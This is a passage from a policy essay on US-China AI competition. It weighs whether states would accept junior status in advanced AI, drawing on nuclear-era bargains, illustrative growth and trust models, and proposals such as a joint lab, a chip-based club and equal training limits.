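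This policy allows purchases of foreign technology. Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips, and some have rented them in data centres in other countries. Mao made a similar distinction in the late 1950s, when he refused the joint fleet but bought Soviet naval plans. In both periods China took foreign technology when it could get it, but tried to avoid needing the supplier's continued consent.

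On 26 July 2025, three days after Trump published his Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang used a conference in Shanghai to propose a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based there. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China's plan promised poorer countries help with infrastructure, training and open models, but did not propose limits on the two leading states.

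The proposal suits China, which would found and host the new body and gain users for Chinese models. It is also more substantial than Zhou Enlai's 1963 call for a world summit to abolish nuclear weapons, because China now has technology to share. The United States is unlikely to join. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

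Beijing has also rejected calls to slow AI development. A general slowdown would preserve the leader's advantage over second-placed China, much as the 1963 test ban favoured the three states that had negotiated it over China, which had yet to test a bomb. Xi speaks about safety instead, and when he met Trump in November he called for coordination to guard against AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the official account reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China could do both without slowing its own work.

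### India, the Gulf states and Europe

India has hedged by developing its own AI while working with American companies and the American government. In March 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, worth about 10,400 crore rupees ($1.25 billion). The mission gives Indian researchers and start-ups cheap access to tens of thousands of chips, most of them American, and supports Indian companies that train their own models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have announced large investments in Indian data centres. In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

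India now seems much less worried about appearing close to Washington than it was in 1967, when it sought protection from both superpowers. But joining Pax Silica did not require India to stop building anything, as joining the NPT would have. India has accepted American supplies while keeping the right to make its own, roughly what it won in the 2008 nuclear waiver.

The Gulf states have gone furthest towards accepting dependence. In 2024 G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. During Trump's visit in May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each if they met American security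 and reporting rules.

The Emirates gave up enrichment in 2009 in exchange for reactors, and their AI deal with the United States is a similar trade. They have given up less this time, since a state institute in Abu Dhabi trains and publishes its own Falcon models. Those models are a small hedge, but they also need imported chips.

European governments talk about independence from American technology but continue to buy it. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the European Union said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. Three months later, France and Germany held a summit in Berlin on Europe's digital sovereignty. The European Commission also wants to help pay for several very large AI computing centres and has set aside €20 billion for them. The centres would be in Europe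 and under European law but would probably run mostly on American chips.

Europe is therefore hedging, but it depends on the United States more than its leaders' speeches suggest. Britain made a comparable choice about nuclear weapons when it built its own submarines and warheads but used American missiles. France, which refused Polaris, has Europe's strongest developer of AI models, Mistral, but Mistral also trains its models on Nvidia's chips.

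Washington has not asked any of these governments to stop developing advanced AI. Their acceptance of American chips is therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept a ban on building the most capable systems.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the September meeting, the White House published a list of agreed outcomes. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, due to meet by November, and a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

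The White House also said both governments would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese account of the November meeting still used the term "artificial intelligence".

Neither government agreed to limit what it builds. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and he has said he fears ending up in a "deep second position". That fear makes an American offer of equal limits unlikely and suggests how the Chinese government might regard a permanent second place.

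On 10 November in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. They would also alert each other directly to serious incidents. He hoped these steps would prevent misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences. These measures suit two competitors who both expect to keep building advanced AI, and they resemble the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 more than any nonproliferation bargain.

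Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Companies headquartered outside the United States now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

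The meeting in Shenzhen lasted about an hour and produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI but no mention of chips. The two governments have agreed only in principle to explore a system for reporting incidents, and what it would cover and how it would work remain unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

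Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi agreed on the value of at least minimal guardrails but "didn't get into definitions", according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, which cites Reuters. At the White House on 20 November he announced "joint guardrails" with China, again without details. This was a real change from his position in September, but so far he has put nothing in writing that China could accept or reject.

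At the same press conference Trump said that the United States was first in AI and China second, and that "whoever wins SI wins". He said he would sell China only "older chips" and would not mind selling it no chips at all. Earlier that week he had suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan, who infers that Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological lead. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but Trump's remarks support the inference.

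This would still not make China junior in the sense used for the nuclear cases, because China has not agreed to forgo anything or to rely on American chips. American policy is also unsettled. Lutnick, who signed the June letter, favours selling chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish, and Trump has acknowledged both views. On 20 November he conceded the weakness of withholding chips, saying that if the United States does not sell them, the Chinese will "make them themselves".

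## Why junior status in general-purpose AI may cost more than forgoing the bomb

Nobody knows how much a state would lose by giving up advanced AI. The nuclear bargains are an imperfect guide because the junior states gave up only one kind of weapon. Advanced AI may be closer to electricity, which economists call a general-purpose technology because it increased military power and raised output across most of an economy.

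*AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that AI has the three marks of a general-purpose technology: it works in many industries, keeps improving, and makes other inventions more valuable. A nuclear warhead has one use, and a civil reactor mostly makes electricity, which a country can also get from coal, gas or sunlight.

### What giving up the bomb cost

West Germany and Japan kept their factories, universities and conventional forces when they joined the NPT. By 1990 each had a larger economy than Britain or France, which both had nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan also avoided the cost of a nuclear force, which had been heavy for France. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, call this a "guns versus butter" trade-off, in which a state that gives up weapons can spend the money on housing or health care. They argue that giving up advanced AI would sacrifice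 economic gains as well as military power, because the systems that strengthen an army would also speed up science and create wealth.

The bomb was also hard to use for gain. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and still cannot make it stop its weapons programme. Nuclear weapons mainly protect their owner from invasion. A state without them therefore lacked that protection, and West Germany and Japan replaced most of it with an American promise to defend them.

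Advanced AI could affect everything those two states kept. It can help design drugs and materials, write the software that factories run on, and find weaknesses in an enemy's networks. A state that went without the strongest systems might fall behind in income, science and conventional arms within the same decade.

The gap might also grow because AI companies already use their models to write code for later ones, so a leader with better AI may improve it faster. By contrast, a state that gave up the bomb in 1970 was not much further behind in 1990, because bombs could do little more by then. And if the junior state uses the leader's AI instead of its own, the leader can switch it off, as the June 2026 suspension showed.

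### An illustrative growth gap

The growth rates in this example are invented. Two economies start at the same size. The leader builds advanced AI and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the junior state gives it up and grows by 5 per cent. After t years the leader is larger than the junior by a factor of:

((1 + leader's growth rate) / (1 + junior's growth rate))^t

Suppose two states start with economies of equal size, and the leader's grows 10 per cent a year while the junior's grows 5 per cent. After 20 years the leader's economy is about 2.5 times as large as the junior's, or (1.10 / 1.05)^20. The leader could offer benefit sharing, which means giving states that hold back some model access, computing power, income or a share in control. If that raises the junior's growth to 8 per cent, the leader's economy is only about 1.4 times as large after 20 years.

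| Junior's growth over 20 years | Junior's final size (start = 1) | Leader's size relative to junior |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent, no sharing | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 8 per cent, with sharing | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| 8 per cent for 10 years, then 5 per cent | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 8 per cent for 10 years, then 2 per cent | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Sharing makes the junior state far richer than it would otherwise be, so a government that cares mostly about its people's incomes has good reason to accept. A government that fears the leader will pay more attention to the last column. If both states spend the same share of output on their armed forces, the leader's military budget is 1.4 times larger even with sharing, and about 2.1 times larger after 40 years.

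The last two rows add a cut-off after ten years. If the junior state's growth falls back to 5 per cent, it has still gained from the bargain. But if it let its own AI industry lapse and grows by only 2 per cent while it rebuilds, it ends up slightly poorer than a state that never received any help.

The table omits how fast the junior would have grown if it had refused and built its own AI, the figure a government would most want to know. Even with generous sharing, a state that could match the leader's 10 per cent on its own loses by accepting, while one that would manage only 6 per cent alone is better off taking the 8. This is one reason China and the United Arab Emirates might respond differently to the same offer.

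The example also reverses the usual pattern of the twentieth century, when Japan and later China grew faster than the richer United States by adopting technology that others had developed. A leader that outgrows everyone else for 20 years would need some way to stop other countries from catching up like this.

### Whether a leader could keep pulling away

Tom Davidson asks how that could happen in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay that he calls speculative. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. Davidson thinks this could break down once AI and robots can do most human work, because a country could then turn its output into more workers, which would produce still more output. Growth would speed up as an economy got larger. He models this with the equation

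Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is the starting size, t is time, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. An economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current size, so a larger economy always grows faster.

Suppose the leader starts at 100 and initially grows by 5 per cent a year, so k is 0.0005. A follower that starts at 80 then grows by an initial 4 per cent a year. After 15 years the leader is at 400 and the follower at 200. After 18 years they are at 1,000 and about 286. The equation makes the leader's size infinite in year 20, so it can describe growth only for a limited period, before physical limits slow it.

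Davidson considers the objection that countries trade, so the relevant size is that of a trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the rest of the world could trade without it and outgrow it. A single country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks the United States might reach that share, since Britain's share of the world economy rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

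No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, but he thinks a leader that expected very fast growth might accept a temporary loss.

Davidson accepts the objection that other countries copy the leader's technology. They can take apart a robot, train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use, or learn from a published chart. The leader's own companies would also want to sell abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. He concludes that the leader probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's chip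 controls to shut out authoritarian countries.

Davidson expects copying to be hard to prevent. A junior state that promised not to develop advanced AI would make this much easier for the leader by agreeing not to copy.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks Davidson overestimates copying. The commenter argues that once AI systems do the research, no human employee will know the secrets, so human spies will have nobody to recruit. The commenter may be right about spies, but this secrecy would not stop anyone from buying a product and studying it.

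Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much. If they are right, the gap between leader and junior would be far smaller than in either example.

### A supplier that can stop the supply

Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains how ordinary trade gives a government power over foreigners. Global networks for money and information tend to grow around a few hubs, because a service is more useful when more people already use it and because large providers are cheaper. Businesses build the hubs for profit, but a government that controls one can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

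Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. European banks and some American ones built this shared system in the 1970s, with headquarters near Brussels, because they worried about depending on one owned by a New York bank. It carried its first message in 1977, and by 2016 it linked about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. That gave governments a single point where they could cut off a whole country, and in 2012 the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

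To exploit a hub on its territory, a government needs domestic laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman judged that the United States could collect information from the internet on a huge scale but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off. It has such institutions for AI, because export control law covers both Nvidia's chips and models that foreigners use over the internet.

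The panopticon effect would also matter to a junior state. If its ministries, banks and laboratories all sent their questions to a foreign company's model, that company could record them, and its government could demand the records. The Trident missiles that Britain leased and the fuel that Japan bought gave their suppliers no comparable information.

Farrell and Newman do not apply this logic to goods that many suppliers sell without any shared infrastructure, and open-weight models come close to that description. The leader cannot take away a model that a state has downloaded and runs on its own computers. But the leader can still refuse to sell that state new chips, and no developer has to publish its next model.

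Dependence also runs both ways. *The Weaponized World Economy*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that the United States now faces the kind of economic coercion it has used on others. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets that American manufacturers needed, and Washington eased some of its own controls in return. A junior state that supplies something the leader cannot easily replace is much less likely to be cut off than one that only buys.

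### What a junior state could gain

The benefits on offer could also be much larger than anything in the NPT. A reactor takes years to build, costs billions of dollars and supplies one country's grid. An AI leader could in principle let a rival catch up in an afternoon. Goldstein and Salib point out that a trained model is computer code, which the leader can copy for another country at almost no cost while keeping its own.

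Running the model takes computing power, however, and a country with 10,000 times less of it than the leader can run 10,000 times fewer copies. Goldstein and Salib therefore think that the United States and China would also have to split the computing power for running AI roughly equally. This would be a large sacrifice for the leader, and it would continue for as long as the bargain lasted.

Widespread use may also matter more than invention. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang 2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding says that the leaders of past industrial revolutions were the countries that spread general-purpose technologies across their whole economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions. In his account, Germany led in new chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead because it put machine tools, and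 people trained to use them, into many industries. On this view, a junior state with good engineers and schools could do very well with AI developed elsewhere.

Ding does not think every country would find this easy. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China, a 2023 paper of his finds that China is much worse at spreading new technology than most people assume. His history also concerns machines that kept working after the sale. A foreign government could not switch off a lathe in Ohio, and American firms were free to learn how to make better ones. A junior state might depend on AI that a foreign government could switch off, and might not be free to learn how to build better systems.

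Technologies also take time to spread. According to *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), AI would need decades and many complementary inventions to reach its full effect if it followed the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies. AI has spread faster than that in some uses, but slow adoption in factories, hospitals and government offices would shrink the yearly growth gap and give a junior state more time to reconsider.

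Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that no country will stay ahead in AI for good. He says leads are short, and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He also cites reports that American forces planned operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model because certifying newer ones takes so long. If that is typical, a state one or two generations behind may be at little disadvantage on the battlefield.

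But leads have been short because rivals kept building, as the Soviet Union did after it refused the Baruch Plan. Graylin's argument gives a leader good reason not to count on a lasting advantage, but it gives a rival little reason to promise to stop building.

### Ukraine and the danger of having no bomb

Forgoing nuclear weapons can also harm a state far more than it harmed West Germany or Japan. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world. It agreed to send them to Russia and joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state. In return, the United States, Britain and Russia promised in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in February 2022. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine needed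 a nuclear deterrent against Russia, and many people now think he was right.

Ukraine's case is less clear than it sounds. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine would have had to take over or rebuild the warheads while nearly bankrupt and under pressure from both Russia and the United States to give them up. The Budapest Memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine, so it was a much weaker promise than the one West Germany had. Ukraine's experience mainly shows that such assurances are worth little. Still, a state at risk of conquest has more to fear from it than from growing three percentage points a year more slowly than its rival.

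North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons still make an invasion far too dangerous. Fearon expects this to remain true even if AI makes another country enormously rich. To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide weapons inside the attacker's own country.

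Goldstein and Salib take the opposite view, arguing that coming second in AI "could mean annihilation" if war broke out. Fearon's argument is more convincing because he explains what an attacker would have to do, while they mostly assume that AI would make such an attack possible. He accepts that AI could help an army take territory from a state without nuclear weapons, and that a sudden advantage in cyberattacks could matter for a while. Leaders may also act on what they fear AI can do, whether or not they are right.

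How much a state would lose by accepting junior status in AI depends partly on whether it has nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, China, Russia, India, France and Britain could fall far behind in AI and still be too dangerous to invade. Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, could not count on that.

### What the comparison depends on

China would probably lose more by accepting a permanent junior place in AI than West Germany or Japan lost by giving up the bomb. That judgement depends most on the assumption that AI will raise growth a great deal and that the leader will keep much of the gain. Davidson disagrees with most economists about the first part, and he doubts the second unless the leader works hard to prevent copying. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth, the leader's economy would be only about a tenth larger after 20 years, and benefit sharing could easily make up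 the difference.

How much a junior state loses also depends on what it promises. If it agreed only not to train the very largest models, it could still run and adapt open-weight models and train its own engineers. It would lose much less than a state that also had to get its AI from the leader's data centres. The second state's loss would depend on whether the leader could cut off its supply, which depends on who makes the chips.

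The judgement also assumes that the junior state has some other way to stay safe. China has nuclear weapons, so it can worry about its income and rank. For a state in Ukraine's position, the bomb was probably worth more than any AI system would be. The Emirates could not build the most capable models without imported chips anyway, so they might lose very little by accepting junior status in AI.

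## Which AI bargains rivals could accept

Researchers and commentators have drafted several AI bargains that Washington could offer its rivals and allies. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed a club in which the United States and its allies would regulate their most capable AI models, share the benefits and deny chips to countries that undercut the rules. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a mostly American consortium to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The plan would also share benefits with outside countries that stop training frontier models, the most capable of the day.

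Goldstein and Salib want the United States and China to run a laboratory together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would put equal limits on both countries. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), wants the two countries to keep dangerous AI away from everyone else. According to Newser's *Op-Ed* (2026), he suggested in April that Washington scrap its chip controls in exchange.

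| Proposal | Who would control the best systems? | Who would be exempt? | How would it end? | What would stop a cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit sharing for states that hold back | The consortium | The consortium | New terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 | A shareholding and promises |
| American-led club | American and allied companies | No member, but each regulates its own companies | No date, but members can expel a rule-breaker | Very little, since a cut-off is the penalty |
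| Part-ownership | The consortium, with 52 per cent of votes American | The consortium | As for benefit sharing | Shared kill switches and divided model files |
| Joint laboratory | The United States and China | Neither | No date | Each has its own version and about half the computing power |
| Equal limits | Each state keeps its current systems | Nobody | When AI can advance safely | There is no shared system to withdraw |
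| Treaty aimed at third parties | The United States and China, separately | Both, in effect | No date | Nothing beyond the agreement itself |

### How long a junior state can trust a bargain

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a bargain is worth 100 to the junior state if the leader keeps it and 20 if the leader cuts the junior off. Refusing, and building its own AI, is worth 70. If p is the probability that the leader keeps its word, the junior gains by accepting only if:

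100p + 20(1 − p) > 70

This means p must be above 0.625. If the leader has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the bargain in any year, the probability that it lasts five years is 0.95^5, or about 0.77, so the junior would accept a five-year term. The probability that it lasts 20 years is only 0.36, so the junior would refuse a 20-year term. The longest term it would accept is nine years.

| Illustrative junior state | Value if cut off | Value of refusing | Trust needed | Longest term it accepts |
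|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state above | 20 | 70 | 0.625 | 9 years |
| Keeps some working models and chips after a cut-off | 50 | 70 | 0.4 | 17 years |
| Could build little alone | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 27 years |

All three states would refuse a permanent bargain, because even a small yearly risk of betrayal makes betrayal almost certain eventually. A junior state would accept permanence only if being cut off left it no worse off than refusing. This reasoning fits Iran's position that it may suspend enrichment for some years but will not give it up.

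The example undervalues long bargains, because it counts a betrayal in year 19 as if the junior partner had gained nothing in the first 18. Real patrons also vary widely in how long they keep their commitments. The United States left the 2015 agreement with Iran within three years, but it has supplied Britain with missiles for almost sixty.

A right to leave makes a long agreement safer for the junior state if that state can still build its own AI when it leaves. Japan, for example, kept much of the industry it would have needed to build a bomb. The same right would be nearly worthless to a country that had closed its AI laboratories for 15 years.

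### Benefits that the leader can take back

O'Keefe's club relies on control of chips. He puts the American and allied share of the chip supply chain at more than 90 per cent by value. A member that broke the safety rules would risk expulsion and lose access to the most advanced hardware and software. He suggests formal procedures to restrain the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members, but does not say how those procedures would work.

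The benefits he lists include cheap access to models, reserved computing capacity, help in building local skills, and cash. He worries that states might take chips and model files and then leave, so he wants benefits that are "robust to their defection". But if a departing member cannot keep a benefit, the leader can probably withdraw it from a loyal member too. Training is an exception, since the Soviet Union could not take back what its specialists had taught in China when it recalled them in 1960. A leader aware of this will prefer to offer access to models on its own computers.

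Forethought's proposed consortium has the same difficulty with countries outside it. They would get cheap but restricted access to models, trade in AI products, shares, and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with countries that kept training frontier models.

States with few alternatives might still agree to give up frontier AI. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January. Joining was a much smaller step than giving up frontier AI, but it suggests how attractive American technology is, even to governments that have no diplomatic relations with each other.

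### Intelsat's votes and American rockets

Forethought modelled its consortium on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone but wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in poorer countries. In 1964 it agreed interim terms with European governments, Canada, Japan and Australia.

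Intelsat members invested money and received satellite service, returns on their investment and free access to inventions. Votes were based on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent, and its share could not fall below 50.5 per cent as others joined. Important decisions also needed 12.5 per cent of the votes from other members. On matters such as budgets and launches, this fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so if all three sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

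European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they settled for a promise of new negotiations later, when they expected to be stronger. The permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40 per cent, took management away from the American company COMSAT by 1979, and set out a procedure for approving separate regional networks.

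The United States agreed to this loss of control. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations, 1981), the new terms needed approval from states holding two-thirds of the investment quotas, so Washington could have blocked them with its majority. By then it had what it most wanted, a network that had reached every continent in 1969.

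The United States also still had the rockets to launch satellites. In *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, sent to COMSAT's president in January 1971, U. Alexis Johnson proposed that Washington promise to launch Europe's planned regional satellites only if two-thirds of Intelsat's members approved. He saw "only the remotest possibility" of such a vote if the United States objected.

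France and West Germany built two Symphonie satellites and launched them from Florida in 1974 and 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* explains that NASA's contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian use, so the satellites could not compete with Intelsat. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* reports that Hubert Curien, a former head of the French space agency, credited the Symphonie experience with helping to bring about Ariane, the European rocket. Intelsat's European members had votes, but they needed their own launcher before they could act against American wishes.

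Chips could give the United States similar leverage over an AI consortium. To prevent this, Forethought proposes giving each founding government part of the encrypted model weights (the files that contain the trained model) and a kill switch for the data centres. Using the weights would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. In a consortium of nine, eight founders could unlock the model without the United States and run it in the half of the data centres outside American territory, but the United States would have a kill switch for those too. Every founder could therefore destroy the project, which protects each of them better than a minority vote would but does not guarantee supply.

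Waiting to renegotiate could also be riskier than it was for Europe. If AI speeds up AI research, the allies might be weaker when the interim terms expire. The note is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

China would get much less than the founders. Forethought would encourage it to join, but not as a founder, so it would have neither a kill switch nor part of the model weights. Mao refused even a half share in a joint fleet with the Soviet Union in 1958.

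### Bargains without a junior side

Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading American AI company with a leading Chinese one into a joint laboratory funded by both governments. It would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. Goldstein and Salib do not think just promising to share models would be credible, because either country could secretly build a better one. A joint laboratory solves this problem as long as it stays ahead of all others.

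That would require both governments to put their best people and most of their money into a project that neither controls. Mao's question about who would be in charge of the fleet would come up again during training, although each country could run its own version afterwards. The United States would also have to give up its lead, which no patron did in the nuclear cases.

Equal limits would require less cooperation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the number of calculations used to train a model. States would keep today's safe applications, and inspectors would track AI chips, which are much easier to count than software. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that missiles have detectable signatures, while an algorithm's full range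 of uses is hard to discern. Inspectors would still have to find smuggled chips and learn who was renting computing power.

Equal limits would still leave the United States with better models and far more chips, so China could repeat its complaint about the 1963 test ban. The complaint would be weaker if the limits came while the United States was still only months ahead.

### A treaty aimed at everyone else

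Mallaby would give China the kind of senior role that de Gaulle wanted for France in 1958. In an interview with The Wire China in May 2026, he proposed that the American and Chinese governments review models before release, much as American regulators review medicines, and stop companies from publishing powerful open-weight models. He would keep the chip controls at first and possibly loosen them later as a "sweetener". Other countries would have to sign, he says, because none has its own supply of AI technology.

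This treaty would recreate the NPT with two senior states and leave India and France among the junior ones. China would give something up too, because its companies win users by publishing open-weight models. But one Chinese chief executive told Mallaby he was unsure how much longer his company could publish them. Mallaby also expects Beijing to protect its own networks by restricting models with strong hacking abilities. The treaty would not stop a later American president from restoring the chip controls, so China would have good reason to keep making its own chips.

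Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, told Mallaby that the nuclear comparison is poor. Governments know what a nuclear weapon is, and it looks nothing like a reactor. The same AI model can do both harmless and dangerous work, which makes it hard to define what a treaty would ban.

### Chinese distrust of arms control

Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, thinks Beijing would see any limit on its AI as arms control. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that leading Chinese military strategists call arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe the Soviet Union's concessions to Washington contributed to its decline. When the two governments held an AI dialogue in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

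McGuire helped run those controls, so he knows them first-hand but also has a reason to defend them. Mallaby found a different mood when he visited four Chinese cities in 2026. In about 30 conversations, academics and company leaders raised AI safety without prompting. But he met few officials, and his translator warned him that the Communist Party mostly wanted to accelerate AI development.

In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, made nearly the opposite claim, that China strongly favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat and knows it is behind. The institute and McGuire agree that China would probably break a treaty but disagree on whether it would want one. Both could be right about different treaties, because a country in second place gains from limits on the leader but loses from limits on itself.

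China's record on nuclear treaties fits this explanation. It rejected the test ban before it had tested a bomb, and it joined the NPT on terms that let it keep its arsenal. In 2024 it agreed with the United States that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, which barely constrained either country. In CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, McGuire describes another precedent, American cooperation with Moscow on coded locks that stop thieves from arming a warhead. Helping to protect AI models from criminal theft would be similar, because neither government would have to give up a capability.

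### Whether China could refuse

In spring 2026, Mallaby estimated that Chinese models were about six months behind American ones, and McGuire estimated eight months. They were arguing for opposite policies, so their near agreement makes the estimates more credible. The best open-weight models are probably not much further behind, because Chinese companies publish many of their strongest models. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, and China took five to finish its own after Moscow withdrew its help. On this evidence, China can refuse subordinate status in AI more easily than it could refuse it in nuclear weapons in 1959.

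But China stays close partly by using American technology. Chinese companies rent American computing power, smuggle chips, and train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation). McGuire estimates China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. By his account, Huawei's best chip is about five times worse than Nvidia's, and Huawei's own plans imply the gap will grow to 17 times in two years. He thinks by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough chips to train a leading model in a reasonable time, unless it can import them.

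If he is right, refusing will become more expensive for China, though it would still have its existing models and engineers.

### Whether a large lead makes consent unnecessary

McGuire would use the chip shortage to pressure China into an agreement. He argues that tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then value even modest limits on American AI, and it would keep its promises for fear of detection and punishment. On a harsher version of this argument, a country that far ahead would not need an agreement.

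The American nuclear monopoly did not bring the Soviet Union to terms, but this does not settle whether an AI lead would bring rivals to terms, because that lead might keep growing. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) think export controls only postpone powerful Chinese AI, because China has enough skilled engineers and will eventually get more computing power. They also expect scale to bring diminishing returns, since ten times more computing power makes a model much less than ten times better.

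Trying for a decisive lead could also start a war. Brundage and Werner warn that if China's leaders came to see American AI as a threat to their rule, they might speed up plans to invade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Goldstein and Salib think that any country facing permanent military inferiority has a strong incentive to attack before the leading country pulls away.

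Washington would need its allies' consent even if it could ignore China's, because the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea provide essential parts of the chip supply chain.

### China, American allies and India

China could accept equal limits or Mallaby's treaty more easily than a place in an American-led club, because neither would require it to depend on American systems. It would probably want any limit to be temporary and would keep its own chip industry running.

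American allies have less reason than rivals to refuse subordinate status. They already rely on American protection, and most could not build frontier AI alone. Mallaby told CFR in June 2026 that complete independence in AI was "kind of a crazy objective" even for the United States. Allies with leverage, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, could ask for more than a supply of chips and models. They could bargain for data centres at home and a copy of the model, which would limit the harm if they were cut off. Forethought suggests that allies with leverage agree on terms among themselves before negotiating with Washington, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. France is the ally most likely to hold out.

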